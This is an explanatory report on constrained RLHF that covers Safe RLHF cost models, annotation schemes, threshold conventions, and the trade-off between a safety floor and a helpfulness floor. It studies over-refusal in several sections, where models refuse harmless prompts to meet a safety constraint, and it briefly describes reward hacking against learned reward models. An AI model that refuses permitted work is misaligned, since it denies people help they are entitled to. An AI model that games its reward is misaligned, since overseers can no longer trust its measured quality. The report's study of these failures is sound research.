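# Training language models under a single safety or helpfulness constraint

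## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its constrained form

Constrained alignment trains a language model on two scores at once. It raises one score, usually for helpfulness, as far as it can while keeping the average of the other, usually for harmlessness, above a chosen level. The approach extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting a language model to people's judgements of its answers. Plain RLHF maximizes a single score without requiring a minimum on a second.

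*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The method usually has three stages, described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers receive a high reward. To add a safety constraint, developers train another scoring network in the second stage and change what the third stage optimizes.

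### The model as a policy

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the model's whole answer. The model produces y one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response given the prompt, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the response is the action.

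This randomness matters for safety because a model can give both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that brought constraints into RLHF, started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, partly because it gave both kinds of answer. Training such a model shifts probability from some responses to others and rarely reduces any response's probability to zero. Training therefore controls averages over prompts and over the responses the model might give to each.

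### Scores from comparisons

RLHF starts from comparisons because it is easier to pick the better of two answers than to rank a hundred. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. For the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) gathered three to six responses per prompt. Since k responses make k(k−1)/2 pairs, six responses yield fifteen comparisons.

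To turn comparisons into scores, most RLHF work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. Each response has a hidden score r(x,y), and the scores determine how often people prefer one response to another:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 annotators in 100 will prefer the first. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95.

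Training a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Dai and colleagues replaced the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. The loss on each pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If two responses score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose the first and 1.31 when the annotator chose the second, so the pairs that the current scores rank wrongly change those scores the most.

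The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, and comparisons alone can't determine where zero lies on the scale. This doesn't matter when training only has to raise a score. But a floor such as "an average of at least 0" has no meaning until the zero is fixed, so Dai and colleagues also had annotators label each answer safe or unsafe.

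### Reward minus a charge for drift

In the third stage, training looks for the policy that does best on this objective:

maximize over π:  E[r(x,y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and π's responses to them. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before this stage. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over π's own responses. The coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

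If a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 2 and 1, and the reference policy gives each half the time, its average reward is 1.5. A policy that gives the better response 90 percent of the time has an average reward of 1.9, and its divergence from the reference is 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, or about 0.37. At β = 0.1, the value in Dai and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for this divergence is 0.04, far less than the 0.4 gain in reward. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, though a smaller shift toward the better response would still increase the reward by more than the penalty.

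The penalty for moving away from the reference model is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Dai and colleagues' three reward models agreed with annotators on 76 to 78 percent of test comparisons. Optimizing a policy hard enough against such a model will produce responses that score highly but that people do not rate highly, a failure known as reward hacking or overoptimization. The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Chittepu and colleagues add that it also preserves the quality of the language.

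The penalty is asymmetric. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* (2026) that it penalizes the policy for placing probability where the reference would not. If the reference gives a response zero probability, any policy that gives it a positive probability incurs an infinite penalty, so Chittepu and colleagues admit only policies that give probability solely to responses the reference could produce.

The first RLHF work on language models adjusted β automatically to hold the divergence near a target, and later recipes settled on a small fixed value. According to Lambert, many recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents omit the penalty. Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, train without a reference policy. Much of that training rewards answers that a program can check, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Helpfulness and harmlessness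 scores usually come from learned models, so the original reason for the penalty still applies. Chittepu and colleagues keep the penalty in their 2026 statement of the constrained problem.

### One request, two rankings

A single reward has to represent everything annotators care about, but on some prompts those concerns conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help becoming a serial killer. One response declines and points out that this is illegal, while the other starts to explain the planning and state of mind required. The second response ranks higher for helpfulness because it does more of what the user asked and is better structured, but the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

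The reversal follows from how annotators are instructed to judge helpfulness. Under the rating guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later multimodal version of the method, annotators ignore safety entirely when scoring helpfulness. On its scale from 0 to 3, a bare refusal scores 0 and a refusal that offers a useful next step scores 1. Many prompts raise no such conflict. For example, a full and accurate answer to a request for three tips for staying healthy does well on both helpfulness and safety.

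An annotator who must give one overall ranking has to decide alone, for each pair of responses, how to weigh helpfulness against safety. When Dai and colleagues tried both methods, annotators agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety when they judged the two separately, and 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference. That gap is modest, and the larger drawback of a single ranking is arguably that it fixes the trade-off between helpfulness and harm in the data, where a developer can no longer see or change it.

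### The constrained problem

Once there are two scores, a developer can maximize one and put a floor under the other. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, write the problem this way:

maximize over π:  E[r(x,y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to:  E[g(x,y)] ≥ b

The first line is the unchanged RLHF objective. In the second, g is the constraint function, which gives each prompt-response pair a number, higher for safer responses. E[g(x,y)] is the average of that number over the same prompts and sampled responses as before, and b is the threshold, the lowest average the developer will accept. The solution is the policy with the highest average reward, after subtracting the penalty for drift, among those whose responses average at least b on safety.

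A policy that meets the second line is feasible. One that falls short of b is ruled out however helpful it is, and exceeding b gives a policy no further advantage. Because the bound applies to an average, a feasible policy can still produce some unsafe responses.

The constraint function g can measure properties other than harm. Wachi and colleagues suggest using it to limit political or gender bias, and extend the problem to several constraint functions at once.

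### Signs and thresholds

Papers use different sign conventions for this problem, so readers can easily mistake a strict bound for a lax one. From here on, this report uses the convention of Wachi and colleagues, in which a higher g means a safer response and the average of g must be at least b. The cost, c = −g, is higher for more harmful responses, and its average must be at most d, where d = −b. For example, requiring an average safety of at least 3 is the same as requiring an average cost of at most −3.

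Chittepu and colleagues use a cost and call its ceiling τ. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues also use a cost, but they require the cost plus a threshold d to be at most zero, so their d equals b in the convention above. A larger d makes the constraint stricter, whereas a larger τ makes it looser.

| Source | Bound as written | To demand more safety | Equivalent of b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues | average g ≥ b | raise b | b = 3 |
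| Chittepu and colleagues | average c ≤ τ | lower τ | τ = −3 |
| Dai and colleagues | average c + d ≤ 0 | raise d | d = 3 |

Dai and colleagues set their d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the second and third, which tightened the upper limit on average cost from 0 to −3. Their main statement of the problem omits the KL penalty, which appears only in an appendix on implementation. There they subtract it from the reward and add it to the cost, token by token.

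### Origins in control theory

The constrained form is much older than language models and comes from the study of Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, a controller repeatedly chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends on the old state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs and limits the expected total of each.

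*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) studies how a controller can minimize one cost subject to inequality constraints on others, with quantities such as delays, loss probabilities and throughput. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 operations research paper, studies the same kind of problem with rewards instead of costs. It also proves that the best policy may need to randomize, but that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomizes. With one constraint, such a policy mixes two actions in at most one state.

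Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who train agents under limits on harm or damage, adopted this framework. In October 2023, Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied it to language model training, in what they described as the first integration of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Wachi and colleagues class the language model version as a special case of the general framework. It is simpler because the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action that ends the episode, so there is no later state to plan for and the total over time has only one term.

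The usual training method also comes from safe reinforcement learning. It gives the constraint function g a nonnegative weight λ, called the multiplier, and trains the policy on r + λg, with the KL penalty still subtracted. It raises λ while the average of g is below b and lowers λ when the average is above b.

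## How a harmlessness score is built

Training on r + λg requires a value of g(x,y) for every response the policy samples, which is far more text than people could read. Developers therefore train a scoring network, which Dai and colleagues call the cost model, on human judgements of a limited set of responses, and use its output as the cost c = −g for all the others. Training has no other measure of safety, so a policy counts as feasible if the cost model's outputs are low enough on average.

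### What annotators judge

Safe RLHF takes its annotation scheme from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a sibling project at Peking University. In the first of two stages, annotators read a prompt and response together and check the pair against 14 categories of harm. These include grave harms such as terrorism, child abuse and self-harm, as well as offensive language, lying and cheating, and divisive political topics. Annotators label a response "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category.

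Annotators judge each question and answer together, so a pair can count as safe even if the question is alarming. One prompt in *BeaverTails* asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. If the reply says that stealing is illegal and has serious consequences, the pair can count as safe, although a filter that checked only the question might have blocked it.

In the second stage, annotators see several responses to the same prompt and rank them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues required the harmlessness ranking to place every safe response above every unsafe one, but let annotators choose the order within each group. Unlike the safe/unsafe labels alone, the harmlessness rankings therefore record which of two unsafe responses is worse and which of two safe ones is closer to being unsafe.

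According to Dai and colleagues, about 200 people took a test to qualify as annotators, and the 70 who stayed had matched the researchers' answer key at least 90 percent of the time. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch of judgements and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 percent of the sample. This makes the data consistent, but it also means that the finished score largely reflects the research team's definition of harm. Ji and colleagues add that their annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds, which may narrow the range of views in the data.

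Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed more with each other and with the researchers when they judged helpfulness and harm separately. In spot checks, their agreement with the researchers was at least 90 percent with separate judgments, but below 80 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

Labels and rankings also differ in reliability. In the larger *BeaverTails* dataset, an average of 3.34 people judged each prompt-response pair. They agreed on the safe/unsafe label 81.68 percent of the time, but on which of two responses was less harmful only 60.91 percent of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the rankings are quite noisy.

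### A loss that fixes the zero

Dai and colleagues train the cost model on both kinds of judgement at once. For a pair in which annotators ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, the loss is:

−log σ(c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x,y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x,y₂))

The sign s is +1 for a response labeled "unsafe" and −1 for one labeled "safe". The first term is the comparison loss used for reward models, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two terms are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones.

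If an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which add up to 0.49. If both costs increase by 3, to 5 and 2, the comparison term stays at 0.05 because the difference is the same, but the safe response's label term rises to 2.13 because its cost is now positive. The total rises to 2.18, so training moves the costs back down.

The labels set the score's zero for each prompt separately, which matters because the constraint bounds an average across prompts. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so comparisons alone would allow a different zero for every prompt, and the average would mix unrelated scales.

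Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are comparisons in disguise. For each prompt, imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator finds y more harmful than y₀ is:

σ(c(x,y) − c(x,y₀)) = σ(c(x,y))

An "unsafe" label then counts as a judgement that y is worse than y₀, and a "safe" label as a judgement that y is better. Nobody has to write y₀, because the formula uses only its cost, which is zero by definition.

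If the cost model is well calibrated, about 88 in 100 annotators would judge a response with a cost of 2 unsafe, and about 5 in 100 would judge a response with a cost of −3 unsafe. This interpretation is less useful for extreme costs. On test data from the first round of training, costs ran from roughly −20 to 20, and σ(10) is already 0.99995. The difference between costs of 10 and 15 therefore corresponds to no measurable difference in annotators' judgments, but it affects an average as much as the difference between −2 and 3.

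The scale can also change from one cost model to the next. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, and from the second round they added a small penalty on squared costs, which pulls all scores toward zero. A threshold of −3 may therefore require somewhat different behavior from the policy in different rounds.

### How often the cost model is right

Dai and colleagues tested each cost model on picking the more harmful of two responses and on classifying single responses by whether their cost is above or below zero. They also trained a model on data from all three rounds and used it only for evaluation.

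| Accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Classifying one response | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Classification accuracy fell by about ten points after the first round, and the later cost models misclassified about one response in seven. Two changes in the data probably contributed to the drop. The researchers began adding prompts they had written to attack the latest model, and the model itself had become safer, so blatantly harmful responses were rarer. Pairs in which both responses were unsafe fell from 13,687 of 31,335 in the first round to 1,973 of 33,300 in the third. The remaining cases were likely closer to the border between safe and unsafe.

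These averages can also hide weaknesses. Ji and colleagues note that categories such as child abuse and animal abuse are rare in their data compared with violence. A cost model could do badly on a rare category with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

### Can ranking make a safe response look unsafe?

As the policy became safer, the share of pairs in which both responses were safe rose from 41 percent in the first round to 83 percent in the third. Even in these pairs, the ranking term favours giving one response a higher cost than the other. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) argues that this pressure can push a harmless response's cost above the threshold for unsafe.

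If annotators judge k responses to a prompt, they produce k labels but k(k−1)/2 comparisons, which is one comparison per label for three responses, two for five and five for eleven. The argument is that the comparisons therefore dominate the labels as k grows.

The paper gives an example with five responses. A very safe response y₁ has a cost fixed at −0.9. Another response, y₂, is also safe, but annotators consistently find it slightly more harmful than y₁. If N comparisons and K labels bear on its cost c₂, the relevant part of the loss is:

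N · [−log σ(c₂ + 0.9)] + K · [−log σ(−c₂)]

The first part shrinks as c₂ rises and the second shrinks as c₂ falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where they balance:

N/K = σ(c₂) · (1 + exp(c₂ + 0.9))

At c₂ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 1.95. Five responses give ten comparisons and five labels, so N/K is 2 and the best value of c₂ is slightly above 0.1. A response that every annotator called safe ends up with a positive cost.

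The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't describe the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their formula includes both labels every time a pair appears. A response that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times, so the ratio is one to one however many responses there are. With N/K = 1, the balance falls at c₂ = −0.45, halfway between y₁ and the border and still on the safe side.

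No safe response can have a positive cost at the minimum of the published loss, provided that each response's score can vary freely and the rankings place safe responses above unsafe ones. Suppose the highest cost among safe responses is positive. Raising it reduces the loss from each comparison with a safer response at a rate of at most one half, because this response already has the higher cost, but increases the loss from the label counted alongside that comparison at a rate of more than one half. Lowering the cost therefore always reduces the total loss.

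The objection has more force against the version of the loss in *BeaverTails*, which averages the label term over single responses. The ratio is then two to one, though it doesn't increase with k. At that ratio, whether y₂ crosses zero depends on y₁'s cost. A cost of −0.9 is close to zero on a scale that extends to −20. If y₁ had a cost of −5, it would take about 75 comparisons per label to bring y₂ up to zero.

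Pandit and colleagues also calculate the loss for a pair of responses that the cost model orders correctly, scoring the safe one −0.916 and the unsafe one 2.609. They get 12.2 and conclude that the loss penalizes correct scores. However, they enter the safe response where the more harmful one belongs in Dai and colleagues' formula. With the two responses swapped, the loss is 0.44.

This doesn't prove that a trained cost model scores safe responses correctly. In a real network, the scores can't be adjusted independently because the same weights produce all of them, and the network learns from rankings on which annotators often disagree. Researchers have to measure how many safe responses it scores incorrectly.

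### Keyword errors and a classifier trained on labels

Pandit and colleagues did measure it, and they propose replacing it with a cost model that doesn't use comparisons. They retrained the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small chat model that had already received safety training, and gave it a new output for the probability that a response is unsafe. The training data were 2,500 prompt-response pairs, each with an absolute label. Any response containing information that could help someone do harm counts as unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose. The team deliberately included harmless responses that contain alarming words, such as "hacking" in an educational setting.

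They then scored the same responses with both models. Their tables give all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, although Safe RLHF's costs can be positive or negative. If they converted the costs with the logistic function, the border between harmless and harmful responses moves from zero to 0.5.

| Prompt | Response | Safe RLHF cost model | Pandit and colleagues' cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ways of killing time at the airport | Suggests reading, games and music | 0.586 | 0.018 |
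| How forensic investigators detect poison | Describes laboratory methods | 0.598 | 0.020 |
| How to crush the competition at a bake sale | Gives baking and publicity tips | 0.724 | 0.419 |
| A good place to commit a murder | Refuses and suggests seeking help | 0.985 | 0.076 |

The last row is the most worrying because the Safe RLHF model gave the highest cost of the four to a refusal, which is about as safe as a response can be. This fits Pandit and colleagues' explanation that the model responds more to words like "murder" than to how the response uses them.

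Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier they trained on the matching training data flagged 22 of the safe responses and missed 8 of the unsafe ones.

The first result amounts to 58 percent accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 85 percent that Dai and colleagues reported for their later models and the 96 percent for their first. A model that catches every harmful response but also flags nine in ten harmless ones may have its cut-off in the wrong place. If so, the damage is limited, because a developer can cancel a constant error in the cost by moving the threshold d. Moving the threshold can't correct errors tied to particular words, however, and a policy trained against such errors would learn to avoid those words, which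 is one route to over-refusal. The uneven scores in the table suggest that at least part of the error is tied to particular words.

Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. On responses from a Safe RLHF policy, their cost model was correct for 225 of the harmless prompts and 187 of the harmful ones, while Safe RLHF's cost model was correct for 18 and 14. Human judges applying the same criteria scored 221 and 179. These counts make sense only if a cost model is "correct" whenever it classifies a response as safe. If so, a model that classified every response as safe would get a perfect score, and the new cost model's higher score than the human judges' means it is somewhat lenient.

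A test on 1,000 other responses from the Safe RLHF policy gives a more balanced view. The new classifier labeled 786 of them safe, and a human expert agreed on 714 of those, or 91 percent. The Safe RLHF model labeled only 94 safe, and the expert agreed on 86, also 91 percent. The two models' "safe" labels are therefore about equally accurate, but the Safe RLHF model misses hundreds of safe responses.

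### Which score trains a safer model?

A cost model that classifies well is not necessarily better for training, and experiments on this point conflict. Dai and colleagues found that training improved harmlessness much less when they replaced their cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier.

In a similar test, Ji and colleagues trained 14 classifiers, one per category of harm, and used either the highest or the average of the 14 probabilities as the cost. They then used GPT-4 to compare each trained policy's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, the model every policy started from.

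| Cost used in training | Judged more harmless than Alpaca-7B | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and labels combined | 82.57% | 85.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifiers | 64.50% | 74.00% |
| Average of 14 classifiers | 59.07% | 69.43% |

Pandit and colleagues found the reverse. Their full method also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, but in one arm of the experiment they kept Safe RLHF's training method and replaced only its cost model with the new classifier. Human evaluators judged 64.0 percent of the policy's responses safe with Safe RLHF's cost model and 75.3 percent with the classifier. On JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts that seek harmful output, the share rose from 57.0 to 71.0 percent. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, recorded a similar gain, from 53.0 to 68.0 percent.

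Classifiers may do worse because they learn only to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Once a classifier is certain that two responses are unsafe, it has learned nothing about which is worse, so a policy that usually produces harmful responses gets little guidance toward less harmful ones. Rankings supply that guidance. According to Dai and colleagues, rankings give the direction for training and labels give the threshold. Without the labels, there would be no zero against which to adjust the multiplier, and the method would reduce to a fixed weighted sum.

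But the two groups tested different kinds of classifier. Ji and colleagues combined 14 separate predictions, and the gap between the highest and the average shows that how they are combined matters. Pandit and colleagues trained one classifier on whole responses. They also started from a newer network with prior safety training and used data written specifically to defeat keyword matching, whereas Safe RLHF's cost model started from the original LLaMA-7B. Pandit and colleagues' result therefore shows that a better-trained cost model produces a safer policy, but not that dropping the comparisons improved the cost model.

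The measures also differ. The Peking University figures are based on judgements of which of two responses is less harmful, which is what the rankings record. Pandit and colleagues measured the share of responses that are safe, and labels record whether a response is safe. Each cost model did best on the kind of judgement its designers trained it to predict.

To isolate the effect of the loss, an experiment would train two cost models from the same network on the same responses, one with comparisons and one without, and then train a policy with each. The test on Safe RLHF's own data comes closest because both models had the same training data, but their networks differed and the test measured only classification. On current evidence, the quality of the labels and the underlying network probably matters more than whether comparisons are included. Keeping both labels and comparisons seems sensible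 when the policy still produces many unsafe responses that differ in severity.

### Many harms in one number

Both groups' labels reduce every kind of harm to a single yes or no. For example, suppose annotators graded each harm in three responses from 0 to 3. Response A contains a mild insult, a mild stereotype, a small lie and a minor breach of privacy. Response B gives working instructions for a weapon and does nothing else wrong. Response C contains only a mild insult.

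| Response | Grades above zero | Unsafe if any applies | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | unsafe | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | unsafe | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | unsafe | 1 | 1 |

The "any" rule gives all three responses the same score. The sum separates them but ranks the collection of minor faults as more harmful than the weapon instructions in B. The maximum correctly ranks B as the most harmful, but it scores A and C equally, so a response that already contains one mild harm can add more mild harms without changing its score.

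The sum may also count one offensive remark twice when categories overlap. In *BeaverTails*, hate speech and discrimination often occur together, with a correlation of 0.408. Ji and colleagues found that responses flagged in several categories were not necessarily more harmful than responses flagged in one, and they suggest this as a reason averaging the 14 classifiers worked worst. If one classifier gives a probability of 0.95 and the other 13 give 0.02 each, the average is 0.09, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 0.95.

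The maximum and the "any" rule have the opposite weakness, because a single false alarm decides the result. If each of 14 checks wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, about 25 percent of harmless responses will receive at least one flag. Adding categories covers more harms but also makes the scoring stricter.

Safe RLHF's rankings recover some of the information about severity that the "any" rule discards, because annotators can rank a gravely harmful response as more harmful than a mildly harmful one. But they only compare responses to the same prompt. If one prompt yields a crude joke and another yields weapon instructions, annotators label both unsafe and never compare them. The network may still learn to give the instructions a higher cost, but the data don't require it. The average cost over prompts therefore depends on a relative weighting of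 the two that nobody chose.

Graded labels would address this. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a successor to these datasets, distinguishes 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and Pandit and colleagues list severity scales among the improvements their own classifier needs. Someone must still decide how many minor harms equal one severe harm before the grades can be combined into one score. Wachi and colleagues' extension to several constraint functions avoids part of that decision by giving each harm its own bound, but it requires a separate score and threshold for each. With a single score, the average can stay the same while insults become rarer and weapon instructions more common.

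## Choosing which goal to maximize and which to constrain

In the constrained problem, a higher maximized score always counts in a policy's favor, but a higher constrained score stops counting once its average reaches b. Suppose helpfulness is maximized, safety is constrained with b = 3, and two policies have drifted equally far from the reference policy. The first averages 4.1 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and the second averages 4.0 and 6. The first policy ranks higher, although the second is far safer and almost as helpful.

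Chittepu and colleagues measured how much helpfulness is lost by keeping average cost further below the ceiling than required. Without training a new policy, they sampled several responses to each *BeaverTails* prompt from an existing model and kept the one with the highest r − λc. Setting λ above the value that just meets the ceiling made the chosen responses less helpful than they needed to be, while setting it below that value broke the ceiling. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty that is zero whenever the average cost is within the ceiling, so it gives no incentive to lower it further.

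### What swapping the goals changes

A developer can also maximize safety and put a floor, h, under helpfulness:

maximize over π:  E[g(x,y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to:  E[r(x,y)] ≥ h

Swapping the maximized goal with the constrained one doesn't make new policies available. With a floor under safety, training maximizes the average of r + λg, minus β times the KL divergence. Dividing that objective by λ leaves the best policy unchanged and gives g + (1/λ)r, minus β/λ times the divergence. This is the objective for a helpfulness floor with a multiplier of 1/λ and a KL penalty of β/λ. So whenever a safety floor affects the solution, some helpfulness floor leads to the same policy.

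The developer fixes the constrained score in advance, so later changes affect the other score. With a safety floor, if the next base model could be both safer and more helpful, training makes it more helpful but no safer. If the developer retrains on more dangerous prompts, meeting the same floor makes the model less helpful. With a helpfulness floor, safety rises in the first case and falls in the second.

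### A floor under safety

Safe RLHF and most methods that followed it constrain safety. The argument is that no amount of helpfulness elsewhere should compensate for safety below a certain level. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this argument for sensitive domains, where trading safety for helpfulness can lead to unacceptable responses.

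A safety floor is also easy to meet. Wachi and colleagues point out that if usefulness doesn't matter, a policy that refuses anything doubtful is easy to obtain, so most reasonable values of b are feasible. But refusing is also an easy way to meet the floor when usefulness does matter. They say Safe RLHF often produces "exaggerated safety behaviors", meaning harmless but unhelpful responses.

This can happen even when the safety score is accurate. Suppose λ = 2 and the prompt is a harmless question about how investigators detect poison. A good answer has r = 3 and g = 1, so r + λg = 5. A refusal has r = 0 and g = 3, which gives 6. Ignoring the KL penalty, training favors the refusal even though the answer is also safe (g > 0). The bound applies to the average, so extra safety on this question helps offset unsafe responses to other prompts. λ falls enough for the answer to score higher only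 when the average can meet the bound without that extra safety.

Refusals can also spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned small models on toxic prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B then resisted more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but rejected over 20 percent of prompts that only looked toxic. In a smaller Qwen model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10 percent during the early and middle phases of training. The study's explanation is that each training step on a toxic prompt also changes the responses to similar prompts. This training had no safety floor, but the same effect could occur in a policy that learns to refuse in order to meet one.

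Over-refusal is not an unavoidable price of safety, however. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models using two rates:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe response | harmful prompt)

Across the models, the correlation between the two was −0.03, or practically none. Results on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, together with toxic prompts, include every combination:

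| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

These models differ in their data and training, so a developer can't use the audit to predict how far over-refusal would rise if they raised b for one of them. But Qwen had low rates of both errors and Airavata had high rates of both, so a developer can't judge safety by counting refusals.

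### A floor under helpfulness

Constraining helpfulness suits a developer who knows how useful the product must be but not how much safety is enough. Training then makes the policy as safe as possible while keeping it at least that useful.

A floor on average helpfulness limits how often the policy can refuse. If full answers score 2 for helpfulness and refusals score 0, a floor of 1.5 allows the policy to refuse at most 25 percent of prompts. If only 5 percent of prompts seek harm, the policy can still refuse another 20 percent that are harmless, and it will do so wherever refusing raises the safety score. If 30 percent of prompts seek harm, the policy must give full answers to some of those harmful prompts to meet the floor.

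The main experiment in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) maximizes safety subject to a helpfulness floor, though the paper's theory concerns serving one group of people while guaranteeing a minimum for another. The experiment uses PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 74,000 training comparisons and 7,000 test comparisons, each labeled with which of two responses is safer and which is more helpful.

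The researchers converted each prompt and response into a list of numbers with an existing text encoder, then fitted one linear score for safety and another for helpfulness. Their policy only assigns probabilities to the two responses already in the dataset for each prompt, rather than generating text. It starts from a reference policy based on the probability Alpaca-7B gives each response. The researchers required the trained policy to close at least 70 percent of the gap in average helpfulness between the reference policy and one that always picks the more helpful response, which set the helpfulness floor at −0.6473.

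| Learned score | Reference, training data | Trained policy, training data | Trained policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (maximized) | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |
| Helpfulness (floor −0.6473) | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
| Shortfall from the floor | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

On the training data, helpfulness ended almost exactly at the floor, as expected when the objective doesn't reward exceeding it. Safety rose by 0.30, a modest gain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators comparing two responses that differ by 0.30 would call the higher-scoring one safer about 57% of the time. Both scores could rise because the reference policy had chosen responses by likelihood and often passed over one that was both safer and more helpful.

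Latham and Moharrami caution that these are learned scores, not measurements of real welfare, and that nothing outside the model justifies the 70 percent figure. They also note that comparisons don't determine where zero lies for each prompt. This is a bigger problem for helpfulness floors, because helpfulness scores usually lack an equivalent of the safe/unsafe labels that fix the zero for harmlessness. Their remedy is to require a minimum improvement over the reference policy, because the unknown zeros then cancel. The zeros cancel this way in their own floor on the training prompts. However, they kept the same number for the test prompts, where the zeros could differ, so finding no shortfall there is weaker evidence.

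The experiment also can't show how much a model that writes its own responses would refuse under a helpfulness floor, and refusal is the behavior that matters most for this choice. The policy in the experiment picks between two existing responses, so it can refuse only if one of them is a refusal.

### When good enough is enough

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely maximize everything they care about. They "satisfice", pursuing some goals as far as possible and accepting any result above a threshold on the rest. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to language models through a method called SITAlign, which works while the model generates text and leaves its weights unchanged. For each candidate next token, SITAlign estimates the scores the finished response would receive. It then adjusts the token probabilities to raise the main score while keeping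 the expected value of each secondary score above its threshold.

The researchers tested whether harmlessness has a "good enough" level by sampling 20 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring them with a reward model and asking GPT-4 which were harmless. Scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. They therefore required a score of at least −12 rather than maximizing harmlessness further. But up to one in ten of these responses was still harmful, which may be acceptable for mild rudeness but not for weapon instructions.

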